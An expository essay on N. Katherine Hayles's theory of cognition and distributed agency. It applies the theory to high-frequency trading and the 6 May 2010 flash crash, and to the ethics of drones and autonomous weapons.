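# N. Katherine Hayles on high-frequency trading, autonomous weapons and distributed agency

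## Hayles's account of cognition and shared agency

N. Katherine Hayles is an American literary scholar who writes about how people and computers perceive, decide and act together. She began as a chemist, and her curriculum vitae lists a master's degree in chemistry from the California Institute of Technology in 1969 and a doctorate in English literature in 1977. She wrote several books on humans and computing, including *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), before *Unthought: The Power of the Cognitive Nonconscious* (2017). Her latest book, *Bacteria to AI*, extends the ideas in *Unthought* to microbes and current AI.

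In *Unthought*, Hayles argues that people and machines now make many decisions jointly, with none of them making the whole decision alone. She applies this idea to high-frequency trading, the automated buying and selling of securities in thousandths of a second or less, and to drones and autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. For this argument she needs a sense of "deciding" that includes machines but excludes physical events such as landslides, which her definition of cognition is meant to supply.

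### What counts as cognition

Hayles defines cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning" (quoted in Daniel Punday, *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities*, Electronic Book Review, 2018). She uses most of these words in a special sense.

In the engineering theory of Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener, information is a quantity that measures how far a message narrows down the possibilities, whatever the message is about and whoever receives it. Hayles wants a concept of information that includes the receiver. In *Unthought Meets the Assemblage Brain* (Hayles and Sampson, 2018), a published dialogue with the media theorist Tony D. Sampson, she prefers the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's phrase, a "difference that makes a difference". A drop in temperature is information for a tree because the tree responds to it.

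Interpretation requires at least two options. Hayles (2019) writes in *Can Computers Create Meanings?* that where only one thing can happen, there is a chain of causes and nothing to interpret. An interpretation can therefore be wrong. For example, a predator follows a bird that seems to have a broken wing, and the bird flies off once it has drawn the predator away from its nest. Similarly, a bacterium moves towards what it takes for food and meets a toxin.

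Choice in this sense does not involve free will. A tree that turns its leaves to catch more sun is following a genetic programme, but the programme contains alternatives, and the light determines which one the tree takes. Hayles usually contrasts this with a glacier, which cannot choose to slide into a shady valley rather than a sunny plain.

Context includes both the surroundings and the body or machine that responds to them. For a computer, Hayles's list includes the dataset, the layers of code, the operating system and any sensors and actuators (parts such as motors, through which a system acts on the world). She takes her idea of meaning from the philosopher John Dewey, who located the meaning of an action in its consequences. Her example is a tree in autumn, which responds to falling temperatures by withdrawing sap from its branches and dropping its leaves. The tree has no representation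 of winter, but its response prepares it for a winter that has not arrived, and the signal has proved reliable over the history of the species. The nearest counterpart in software is the if/else command, which does one thing if certain criteria hold and another if they don't, and each option anticipates a consequence.

The line between tree and glacier is less sharp than the example suggests. Both obey physics, and a complete enough account of the tree's chemistry would presumably predict its leaves as well as mechanics predicts the ice. In the dialogue with Sampson, Hayles distinguishes living from nonliving things by how they can be explained. Engineers can explain a nonliving thing by the forces acting on it, without mentioning choice, but living things respond flexibly to their surroundings, and she thinks an account of forces alone misses this. That difference allows borderline cases,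 as Hayles (2014) acknowledges in *Cognition Everywhere*, an earlier version of the theory.

Computers are a difficult case for Hayles's account of cognition, because the logic gates underlying every program are deterministic. Hayles accepts this but locates interpretation at a higher level, in running programs, where unpredictable inputs, feedback and pseudorandom numbers allow several possible courses. She also treats cognition as a matter of degree. In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages* (Hayles, 2019), plants and simple programs are minimally cognitive, while primates and networked systems with many sensors are far more so. A thermostat would presumably count as cognitive to the lowest degree, which some readers will take as a reason to doubt the definition. Hayles calls anything that performs cognition a cognizer, a class that includes every living thing and many technical systems.

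### Cognition without awareness

Hayles treats thinking as a small part of cognition. She uses "thinking" only for high-level operations such as abstract reasoning, language, mathematics and composing music, so she does not suggest that trees think.

In *Nonconscious Cognitions* (2017), the opening chapter of *Unthought*, Hayles distinguishes core consciousness, the awareness of self and others that humans share with many mammals and with octopuses, from higher consciousness, which brings verbal narrative and a self that knows itself as a self. Beneath both lies nonconscious cognition, which introspection cannot reach. Drawing on neuroscientists such as Antonio Damasio and Stanislas Dehaene, she credits it with assembling signals from the body into a coherent picture, synchronizing sight and sound, and finding patterns too subtle for conscious attention. It also keeps consciousness, which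 is slow and has little capacity, from being overwhelmed by detail. As an everyday example, she describes how something in her body keeps track of time while she sleeps, so that she wakes within a minute or two of a time she has set herself, such as five in the morning.

Hayles distinguishes nonconscious cognition from Freud's unconscious, a store of repressed wishes and memories that surface in dreams, slips and symptoms. Because the unconscious communicates with consciousness, she groups the two together as "modes of awareness". Nonconscious processes, such as those that combine the input of two eyes into one scene, involve no repressed wishes.

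Hayles argues that computers resemble human nonconscious cognition much more than conscious reasoning. Both process information faster than consciousness can, draw inferences from patterns, and keep awareness from being flooded with data. Consciousness lags behind perception by several hundred milliseconds, and a machine can act within that delay. Hayles uses the term "punctuated agency" for what algorithms do in intervals too short for people to act in.

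### The cognitive assemblage

Once people and machines both count as cognizers, they can belong to one system, which Hayles calls a cognitive assemblage. Louise Amoore, in *Thinking with Algorithms*, quotes her definition of it as an "arrangement of systems, subsystems, and individual actors through which information flows". The members interpret and change that information, and their decisions affect one another. Hayles takes the word "assemblage" from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, and also draws on the sociologist Bruno Latour. Members can join and leave, but she insists that an assemblage is not an "amorphous blob", because particular sensors, actuators and cognitive processes give its interactions a precise structure.

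Hayles's peaceful example, in the dialogue with Sampson, is a busy airport. She sketches it in a few sentences, so the steps given here come from the ordinary routine of air traffic control. Radar sends out a signal, and a transponder aboard an approaching airliner replies with an identity code and an altitude. Software joins successive replies into a track, estimates speed and heading, and puts a labelled mark on a controller's screen. If two tracks seem likely to come too close, it raises an alarm. So far instruments have done the sensing, and a program has interpreted the results and made a small selection of its own about whether to warn the controller.

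A controller considers the aircraft's position on the screen, the wind, the state of the runway and the other aircraft in the queue, decides who lands first, and radios a clearance. The pilots check the clearance against what they see and their instruments. They may decline it and climb away to try again, for instance if a vehicle is still on the runway. Onboard computers turn commands from the crew or the autopilot into movements of the control surfaces, making many small corrections a second. The radar then detects the aircraft's new position, and the controller may have to reorder the aircraft behind it.

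Passengers on a landing plane see the runway and perhaps hear an announcement. Their lives depend on the control tower, but their relation to it is so indirect that Hayles thinks most of them vastly underestimate the part computers play. She thinks people make the same mistake about traffic lights, water supply and the electrical grid, and she would describe a combat drone with its operators, commanders and lawyers in the same terms.

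In everyday speech, the pilots landed the plane, and aviation rules support this by giving the captain final authority over the aircraft. Hayles's description is compatible with that, because distributed agency, in which the power to act is spread over several members and belongs wholly to none, need not be equal agency. But an account of the landing that mentioned only the captain would leave out selections on which the captain's own depended. Hayles had made a stronger claim in 2014, that cognition may sometimes be located in the system and not in any participant. Her example was the honeycomb, which bees build although none of them has a plan of a hexagon. Each bee keeps a certain distance from its neighbours and spits wax while turning in a circle, and the rings of wax press against one another and form hexagons.

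### Forces that do not choose

Airliners also depend on fuel, air pressure and weather, which the new materialists, among them Jane Bennett and Elizabeth Grosz, would count as actors too. They hold that matter is itself active and that humanities scholars have paid too much attention to language and the human mind. Hayles likes much of this, and writes in *Unthought* that their work arrives "like bursts of oxygen to a fatigued brain", in a passage quoted at length in Sampson's *Affect, Cognition and the Neurosciences* (2020). But she complains that they leave out consciousness and cognition, which themselves arise from matter, and that Grosz's idea of "force" does not distinguish between forces that scientists long ago learned to tell apart.

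Hayles's own position is a compromise in which material things can have agency but not cognition. A stone or a hurricane can be an agent because it changes things, but it cannot interpret or choose, so it lacks the flexibility to respond differently when the situation changes. People can harness material forces for cognitive tasks, and in an assemblage, Hayles writes, the cognizers "direct, use, and interpret the material forces" on which everything else depends. She made the same distinction in 2025, when she told the sociologist David Beer, in *N. Katherine Hayles, in Conversation with David Beer*, that the new materialists are right about the agency of physical processes but that such processes have no intentions.

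Sampson thinks she has read these writers selectively. He says they include consciousness but treat it as a late and rather weak product of bodily feeling, and he can cite several who say outright that feeling and cognition are never fully separable. He seems to be right about this, but it doesn't affect her point about the glacier. Sampson would say that a storm makes a "nonintentional" decision when it changes course over seas warmed by human technology. Hayles replies that such talk overlooks what living things can do and rocks cannot. Her distinction is also useful in practice. After something goes wrong, an investigator can ask which members of the system could have responded differently to the same signals, a question that makes little sense for the wind.

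### Processing and feeling

Sampson's main objection is that Hayles still treats minds as information processors. Both reject the theory that the brain is a computer manipulating symbols, but he argues that she has only replaced the symbols with signs. He asks where in the brain the production of signs takes place and whether a scan would reveal it. In the account he takes from Damasio, a brain making a decision is full of feeling. Computers can read emotion from a face, brain waves or the electrical conductance of the skin, but they do not feel it. He compares them to actors, who can only express an emotion.

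Hayles immediately concedes the point about feeling, saying that she completely agrees. In Larsen (2026), *Interview with N. Katherine Hayles and Deena Larsen*, she still describes a large language model as having no emotions. She does not concede the point about signs. When proteins on a cell's membrane detect foreign bacteria and trigger a response, she calls this a sign in the literal sense, because it signifies something to the cell. She offers no scan, and it is hard to see how a scan could decide between her vocabulary and Sampson's.

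Her positive argument is that bodies and machines perform corresponding functions despite their differences. She calls these correspondences homologies and compares them to the forelimbs of a human, a lion and a whale, which differ in form but, she says, do similar work. But biologists call those limbs homologous because they descend from a common ancestor, and use "analogy" for parts that do similar work without one. Brains and computers have no common ancestor, so Hayles is drawing an analogy, as Sampson accused her of doing. The choice of word matters little, though, if the functions really do correspond.

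Hayles gives the dictation program Dragon Dictate as an example of a machine that seems to have intentions. The program has its user repeat words it got wrong and type corrections, and its transcripts come to fit that person's voice and vocabulary. Hayles says that the program intends to produce an accurate text, and that the people who build and maintain it know perfectly well in what sense it does. Living things act to survive and reproduce. In machines, design and purpose take the place of survival, and she holds that this is enough for them to have intentions.

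The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, whose theory of signs Hayles otherwise relies on, disagrees. He sees software as a conduit for its programmers' intentions. Hayles answers that he demands of machines an independence that only organisms need, and that programs which learn by adjusting themselves can operate in ways their makers struggle to reconstruct. Her examples show that a program selects among actions to serve a goal, but not that the goal is the program's own. Hayles half concedes this when she corrects "purposes" to "design mandates", because "purposes" implies that the computer knows it has one. She also leaves ethical responsibility with the humans who design, implement and maintain the systems.

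She handles the philosopher John Searle in much the same way. Searle imagined a man in a closed room who answers Chinese messages by following a rule book but understands none of them. He argued that a computer likewise understands nothing. Hayles asks instead what information the whole system contains and what the system can do with it. Searle could fairly object that this replaces his question about understanding with a different one.

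Hayles's shift of focus from consciousness to cognition is useful for studying markets and weapons. A trading program that cancels an order and a weapon that picks one vehicle out of a convoy both take in signals and choose among possible actions, and other machines and people then have to respond. The order is cancelled whether or not the program feels anything like greed or fear.

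## High-frequency trading and the 2010 flash crash

Hayles wrote about trading algorithms twice. In a chapter of *Unthought*, she treats high-frequency trading as a cognitive assemblage in which the machines act too quickly for people to follow. Her earlier open-access essay, *The Cognitive Nonconscious and Automated Trading Algorithms*, describes how the US stock market works and the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. Much of the essay's detail comes from books by the journalists Scott Patterson and Michael Lewis, both critical of high-frequency traders.

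### How orders reach the market

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell and their prices. Its computer matches the best price first and, where prices are equal, the order that arrived first. Each price therefore has its own queue, and the price may move before the computer reaches a trader at the back. Trading firms pay high fees to save milliseconds by keeping their machines in the same building as the exchange's, a practice called colocation.

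Exchanges also want full order books, so that people can buy or sell without moving the price, which traders call liquidity. Many exchanges pay a small rebate to the "maker", whose order was waiting in the book, and charge a small fee to the "taker", who trades against it. In the essay, Hayles follows Patterson's account of how this system went wrong. The exchanges had become for-profit companies with the fast traders as their largest customers, and they introduced types of order that let those firms stay hidden at the front of a queue while the market moved. Slower traders repeatedly traded against the hidden orders and paid the taker's fee each time.

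Regulation NMS, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought into effect in 2007, made the system more complicated by requiring each order to go to whichever exchange shows the best price. If a share costs $10.00 on Nasdaq and $10.01 on the New York Stock Exchange, a buyer's order must go to Nasdaq. The SEC hoped to turn scattered markets into a single national one. Hayles argues that the rule forced every trading house to watch every market constantly, which only fast software can do. When a better price appeared, an exchange might also suddenly reject an order, send it elsewhere or move it to the back of the queue, and fast traders learned to exploit this.

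Brokers often have to split a large order among several exchanges, and the first part to arrive can reveal the rest to other traders. Lewis describes how Brad Katsuyama, a trader at the Royal Bank of Canada, saw prices rise whenever he tried to buy. *Trading Across Fragmented Markets* measures this effect, finding that trades split across several markets moved prices almost twice as much as trades on a single market, even when they came from small investors. After 90 per cent of the split trades, other traders cancelled orders faster than a human could.

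### Punctuated agency and the temporal gap

In the *Unthought* chapter, Hayles applies her idea of punctuated agency to trading. In a passage quoted in Electronic Book Review, she writes that trading algorithms "draw inferences, analyze contexts, and make decisions in milliseconds" (p. 142). The result is a "temporal gap" between human and technical cognition. Amoore notes that, on the same page, Hayles says this gap creates "a realm of autonomy for technical agency". The autonomy is mainly a matter of timing. People write the programs, set their limits and can switch them off, but nobody approves the individual trades.

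In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) compare human reaction times with the speed of trading hardware. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realize that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice a signal and react to it. A trading chip that was about to go on sale could prepare a trade in 740 nanoseconds, so more than a million such preparations would fit into one second.

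In that time, an algorithm responds mostly to other algorithms. The essay gives the example of a book about flies sold on Amazon. One seller's program set its price at 1.27 times a rival's, and the rival's program set its own at 0.998 times the first. Each round of repricing raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and after some fifty rounds a $199 book cost nearly $24 million. Both programs were working as designed, but anyone who looked at the page would have seen that the price was absurd.

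In the chapter, Hayles takes up the organization scholar Ann-Christina Lange's comparison of trading algorithms to a swarm (p. 163). The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whose work Amoore summarizes, prefers "interaction order", Erving Goffman's term for how people behave in one another's presence. Algorithms wait in queues and change what other algorithms do, and some take part in "spoofing", which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel.

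The essay states that humans may set up these systems but do not control how they operate and evolve. Research on traders at work complicates this. In *Cognition in High-frequency Trading*, Beverungen and Lange (2018) use Hayles's idea that consciousness has costs, chiefly slowness, to challenge accounts in which computers simply exploit the half-second that human perception misses. They find that traders know about these costs and develop ways of paying attention that allow for them. They also argue that the algorithms are necessarily "stupid", and that this, together with competition, limits how far anyone can automate a market.

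### Vampiric capitalism

In the essay, Hayles calls the economics of high-frequency trading "vampiric capitalism". Marx compared capital to a vampire that sucks the blood of workers, but Hayles applies the image to traders who prey on other capitalists by stepping in front of their orders or making them pay fees. She reports the fast traders' defence that they supply liquidity and have narrowed the difference between buying and selling prices, but she thinks the pennies they collect add up to billions that ultimately come from investors.

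Trading records partly support this. In *The Flash Crash* (2010, revised 2014), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues describe a typical manoeuvre, which costs slower traders money. Suppose buyers are bidding for only 100 more futures contracts at a price of 1000.00. Fast traders sell to all of those buyers at once and immediately offer to buy 100 contracts at 999.75. If the price keeps falling, they buy the contracts back for a quarter of a point less and make $1,250 between them. If it doesn't, they are first in the queue to sell at 1000.00 and can get out without loss. In the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders accounted for 34 per cent of the purchases made by taking a waiting offer, but 58 per cent of the last 100 contracts bought before a price rise.

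Hayles goes further and blames high-frequency trading for harming innovation, noting that the number of publicly traded companies fell from 8,200 in 1997 to 4,000 in 2010. This evidence is much weaker because the fall began well before high-frequency trading dominated the market, and companies also disappear from exchanges through mergers and bankruptcies.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was worth about $50,000 and traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes the summary of a joint report on the crash by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Traders were already nervous about Greek debt. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, the value of waiting buy orders for the E-mini had fallen by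 55 per cent since early morning, to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The official report does not name the company, but Hayles and most of the press identify it as Waddell & Reed. The company used an algorithm set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

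According to the essay, high-frequency traders bought these contracts and sold them within milliseconds to other high-frequency traders, who sold them again at slightly lower prices. Each resale added to the trading volume. The algorithm's target was a share of that volume, so it sold more, which led to more resales. The official report describes the same loop.

An example with invented numbers shows how the loop can escalate. Suppose unrelated trading amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute. Each contract the algorithm sells changes hands twice in a calm market and 15 times in a nervous one, including the first sale, before it reaches someone who wants to keep it.

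| Minute | Algorithm sells (calm) | Total volume (calm) | Algorithm sells (nervous) | Total volume (nervous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 11,800 | 900 | 23,500 |
| 2 | 1,062 | 12,124 | 2,115 | 41,725 |
| 3 | 1,091 | 12,182 | 3,755 | 66,325 |
| 4 | 1,096 | 12,192 | 5,969 | 99,535 |

In the calm market, selling soon levels off at about 1,100 contracts a minute, while in the nervous one it keeps growing. With a 9 per cent target, selling keeps growing if each contract changes hands more than about 11 times (1 divided by 0.09), because each contract sold then generates enough volume to trigger the sale of more than one in the next minute. This can happen without any change in the number of people who want to own the contracts, which is why the official report warns that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity.

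Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. during the flash crash, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the roughly 3,300 E-mini futures contracts they had built up, and the price fell by about 3 per cent. Then, in 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Buyers' orders for the E-mini shrank to less than 1 per cent of their morning level.

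At 2:45:28 trading in the E-mini stopped for five seconds, and when it resumed the price steadied and began to climb. The essay mistakenly credits this pause to the New York Stock Exchange. The official report attributes it to the CME, as does CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner. The final version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper explains that the exchange's software pauses trading when a chain of automatic orders would carry the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place until an auction sets a new opening price. The New York exchange did slow trading in some individual shares. According to CME Group, it did so for Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, 24 seconds after the futures had reached their lowest point.

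Individual shares kept falling for some minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover, and here people played a larger part. Hayles writes that many high-frequency traders, alarmed by the volatility, pulled the plugs on their computers. According to the official report, many firms' systems had first paused automatically at preset thresholds so that staff could assess whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether some catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. Many firms withdrew, and some traded by hand but could not keep up. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, normally about $50, sold for a cent because the only buy orders left were "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that dealers post because they must always quote something. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those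 at 2:40, but trades with smaller losses stood. Hayles mentions one person who lost $17,000 selling Procter & Gamble.

### Whether the crash was inevitable

Hayles concludes in the essay that the regulators were wrong to treat the Waddell & Reed sale as the cause of the crash. She argues that the sale may have been the final trigger, but that "system dynamics" made such crashes inevitable. She quotes Katsuyama's complaint, reported by Lewis, that the official account had an "old-fashioned sense of time".

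The official report is closer to her view than she acknowledges. It says that a large automated sale can trigger extreme price movements, but also that the interaction of selling programs with other trading algorithms can quickly destroy liquidity. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) read the report as finding "no one culprit".

The report contains evidence both for and against her claim. The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, using both manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, whereas the whole sale on 6 May took 20 minutes. The choice of algorithm therefore seems to have mattered a great deal. But the algorithm used on 6 May had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the price reached its lowest point. It sold the other 40,000 or so in the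 next six minutes, while prices were rising, so heavy selling was not enough by itself to make the market fall.

Hayles prefers the analysis of Eric Hunsader, founder of the market data firm Nanex. He argued that the selling company's orders had waited passively for buyers and that high-frequency traders caused the damage by dumping their holdings. Kirilenko and colleagues cite contrary evidence from the finance scholars Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who found that half of the company's sell orders were market orders, which take whatever price is available.

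Kirilenko and colleagues had better data than Hunsader, because regulators gave them records showing which account was on each side of every E-mini trade. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded, and classed 16 as high-frequency traders based on their trading in the three days before the crash. Together, these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts on those days or the day of the crash, and the relation between their buying and price changes was the same during the crash as before it. Their holdings were far too small to absorb the gap of about 30,000 contracts between long-term sellers and long-term buyers. In the 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. In the final version, they are more cautious and say that their regressions do not establish causes.

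These results help Hayles's argument in one respect. The fast traders did not have to malfunction or panic for the market to collapse. Their usual trading was enough once a large order arrived in a thin market, though the collapse still required that order. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, add another condition. They find suggestive evidence that the traders who normally keep prices in line across markets had stopped doing so, leaving the seller to rely on the buyers in one market.

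Hayles also cites Nanex's counts of "mini-crashes" in individual shares, which rose from 254 in 2006, before Regulation NMS, to 2,576 in 2007, while the SEC was introducing it, and 4,065 in 2008, when it was fully in force. She takes this to show that the rule greatly increased the likelihood of flash crashes. But three annual totals can't isolate the rule's effect, because automated trading was growing throughout and 2008 was also the year of the financial crisis.

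She says that Johnson and colleagues confirmed Nanex's research, but Hunsader co-wrote their paper, so the confirmation is not independent. They searched price records from 2006 to 2011 for occasions when a share price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent in total in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 (the essay gives 18,530), or about a dozen per trading day across the whole market. Sudden rises were about as common as crashes. The sizes of events lasting more than a second followed a power law, a pattern common in financial markets in which large movements are rarer than small ones by a fixed rule. Crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and rises shorter than about 950 did not follow this pattern. Johnson and colleagues infer that machines alone set prices at these speeds. This is plausible, but their data do not show who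 was trading.

They explain the change with a simple model. Each of *N* traders looks at the last *m* price movements and picks one of 2<sup>*m*+1</sup> strategies. Programs that must act at once can use only a short history, so *m* is small and many of them end up with the same strategy. With 100 traders, *m* = 3 gives 16 strategies, or about six traders to each, while *m* = 9 gives 1,024, so few traders share one. Price swings grow in proportion to *N* when many traders share a strategy, but roughly in proportion to the square root of *N* when few do. In the second case, four times as many traders produce swings only about twice as large.

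Hayles reads this as showing that crashes reflect the normal dynamics of machine trading. But in the same model, adding a few traders with suitably different strategies can steer the market past a crash, so it is too strong to call crashes "inevitable". The paper also invites other explanations of its data. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared such events in US shares across different years and found that liquidity plays the dominant role in producing them. That finding fits the crash of 6 May 2010 well, although that crash took 13 minutes to reach bottom, which gave people time to take part in it.

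### The Sarao case

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, at the request of the United States. The US government brought two cases against him. *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"* (Peterson, 2015) summarizes the allegations that Sarao had spoofed the E-mini market, made $40 million, and played a role in the crash. The economist Eric Aldrich and the astronomer Greg Laughlin, with a colleague at Stanford Law School, re-examined the trades leading up to the crash and concluded that Sarao was most likely not responsible (UC Santa Cruz, 2016). They found the data consistent with the official explanation, a large and clumsy sale in an already fragile market.

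Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, and in January 2020 a US judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. The plea established that he had placed orders he meant to cancel, but not that they caused the crash. MacKenzie observes that prosecutors charge humans, not algorithms, with spoofing. The offence depends on what someone intended when placing an order, so prosecutors have to look for a person even when software sends and cancels the orders.

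### Rules and redesign

Hayles calls the rules of the SEC and other bodies "crucially important", but she also says that every new regulation brings new ways to game the system. She takes Regulation NMS as evidence that machine trading is extremely sensitive to small changes in the rules. The stronger claim, that there was "zero chance" of regulation solving the problem, is Lewis's summary of what Katsuyama and his colleagues concluded. Hayles is drawn to their alternative, the Investors Exchange (IEX), which they designed to give fast traders as little advantage as possible. IEX sends incoming orders through a long coil of fibre-optic cable, a "speed bump" that delays them by 350 microseconds so that the exchange can update its prices before a faster trader takes advantage of the old ones.

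Daniel Punday, reviewing the book in Electronic Book Review, reads the chapter as dismissing regulation altogether and calls this "unnecessarily pessimistic". He notes that Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton both proposed taxing high-frequency trading in 2016, and says a tax would have reduced it. It might well have, but markets would not necessarily have become fairer or safer. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues argue that fast traders would pass the cost on to others, with the least sophisticated investors paying most. They recommend redesigning markets instead, especially by adding short pauses followed by auctions, and on this point they are closer to Hayles than to Punday.

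Redesign and regulation are harder to separate than the essay suggests, however. IEX needed the SEC's approval to become a full exchange, which it received in 2016. After the flash crash, regulators and exchanges also introduced a five-minute trading pause for any S&P 500 share whose price had moved 10 per cent within five minutes. In Hayles's terms, the pause is an inflection point, a place where a small intervention can change how a whole assemblage behaves, and a regulator helped create it. According to a study of the crash summarized by the CFA Institute, the reforms should limit such disruptions but not rule them out. INSEAD Knowledge lists further flash crashes in 2013, after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and in 2019.

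Some economists would go further than IEX and replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a fraction of a second and then execute them together at a single price, so traders would gain nothing by arriving a microsecond earlier. Exchanges already open the trading day with an auction, and the CME's five-second pause ended with one, but most US share trading during the day is still continuous. In September 2025 the SEC held a public roundtable on whether to keep the best-price rule, which had taken effect 18 years earlier and whose side effects Hayles had complained about roughly a decade before.

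Hayles does not expect humanities scholars to contribute much to drafting such rules, which requires detailed knowledge of markets. She wants them to learn the vocabulary of finance well enough to argue with economists and traders about what markets are for. She notes that the stock market began as a way for new companies to raise money and for ordinary people to invest in them, and she thinks high-frequency trading serves neither purpose.

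## Drones and autonomous weapons

A person normally approves each shot from a combat drone, unlike the individual trades of a high-frequency trading firm. In *Cognitive assemblages*, Hayles (2016) asks how such systems distribute agency and how their members should share technical, social, legal and ethical responsibility. She returned to drones a year later in *Unthought*, moving from piloted aircraft to autonomous ones, which were then still mostly at the planning stage.

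### From the piloted drone to the swarm

A piloted drone makes many small choices by itself. In Electronic Book Review, Punday mentions that it controls its own fans to stay level. It repeatedly measures its tilt, compares that with the position it should be in, and speeds up one fan or another, faster than a pilot could. The drone has taken over only balance from the pilot, who still decides where to fly, what to look at and, on an armed drone, when to fire. A human body also keeps its balance mostly without awareness, so the drone is a good example of the likeness Hayles sees between computers and nonconscious cognition.

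Few pilots decide alone whether to kill someone. In a passage that Punday quotes (p. 37), Hayles adds "tactical commanders, lawyers, and presidential staff" to the assemblage, and says that technology plays "constitutive and transformative roles" in it. Typically, analysts watch the video, sometimes for weeks, and say who they think is in it. A lawyer advises whether an attack would be legal, and a commander, or the White House for some strikes, approves or refuses it. Software steadies the picture, keeps the camera on a moving vehicle and, in newer systems, marks objects that may deserve attention. Bomber pilots once made more of these judgements from the cockpit, but in a drone strike several groups of people make them, often thousands of miles from the target. They all depend on images that software has already processed.

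An autonomous drone would make the last selection as well. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives the example of a weapon that searches for enemy tanks and destroys them. People choose the type of target and decide whether to launch. The weapon then picks out a tank and attacks it without anyone approving the shot. Its programmers can't predict which tank it will attack, or where or when. In a swarm, the drones would also divide the work among themselves. By 2021 at least eleven states had announced research programmes on military swarms, according to *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*. These states hope to copy the way natural swarms organize themselves, as the bees Hayles describes do when they build a honeycomb.

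Hayles writes that autonomous drones and swarms would have "different distributions of choices, interpretations, and decisions" (p. 136, quoted by Amoore), but would still belong to a "complex assemblage involving human and technical cognizers". People would design the weapons, define their targets, choose the day and place of the attack, and repair any weapons that returned. So Punday describes the autonomous drone as merely an extreme version of the piloted one.

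This is hard to dispute, but it rules out very little. A landmine has a designer, a manufacturer and a soldier who buried it, and it may kill a farmer thirty years later, when the army that laid it no longer exists. People were part of that system too, though by then none of them could prevent the explosion. Hayles's claim that agency is distributed is more useful than her claim that people are part of the system, because it leads us to ask who chose what, and how long before the attack.

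Punday complains that Hayles's interest in future technology, including fully autonomous drones, makes her analysis "unnecessarily tentative". In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bächle and Bareis (2025) partly support him, saying that weapons completely beyond human control are largely a conceptual possibility and not yet a military reality. But the US Defense Department definition of an autonomous weapon that they quote requires only that the weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Phalanx, a gun that warships have carried for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, can do that in automatic mode.

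### Who carries more of the responsibility

On the same page of *Unthought*, Hayles refers to an "asymmetric distribution of ethical responsibility in whether actions are finally taken". Amoore applies the phrase to a person who is involved in technical systems but must answer for what they do. The phrase doesn't specify who has the larger share, but Hayles left ethical responsibility with people in her dialogue with Sampson. On this reading, software may make most of the selections in a drone strike and still have little or none of the responsibility, because it doesn't know what the selections are for.

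The words "finally taken" suggest that responsibility is heaviest for whoever can still stop the action. With a piloted drone, that is the crew and the commander who approves the shot. When an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody is in that position, so responsibility has to fall on earlier decisions, especially the decision to launch. Leveringhaus reaches a similar conclusion without using Hayles's terms. He argues that commanders who use such a weapon know it may behave in ways they have not foreseen, and that they impose this risk on anyone nearby.

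Hayles writes that "when we design technical cognitive systems, we are partially designing ourselves" (p. 141), and that a society with a humbler view of the human role could decide together how much autonomy its machines should have. According to *N Katherine Hayles*, a listener's account of one of her lectures, she ended by describing a choice between growing more dependent on decision-making machines and continually questioning that dependence.

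### The capacity to refrain

In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2016) describes autonomous weapons as machines that carry out targeting decisions their programmers have made, so he agrees with Hayles that people remain involved. He objects, more specifically, that artificial agency replaces human agency in the killing itself. A soldier with orders to shoot may see that the enemy is wounded or very young, and hold fire. In his later chapter, Leveringhaus says that autonomous weapons take away people's ability to revise a decision to kill.

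One reply is that drone warfare has no purely human agency to protect. An operator can hold fire because a child has walked into view only if the camera is pointing the right way and the picture is sharp enough to show a child. If software has labelled the figure a probable fighter, the operator is already reacting to a machine's interpretation. This fits Hayles's account, in which the decisions of each member, human or machine, affect the others.

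The reply is correct about drone crews, but it doesn't refute most of Leveringhaus's argument. It still matters to the person targeted whether a system of people and machines includes someone who can show mercy and refuse at the last moment, even if that someone relies on a camera.

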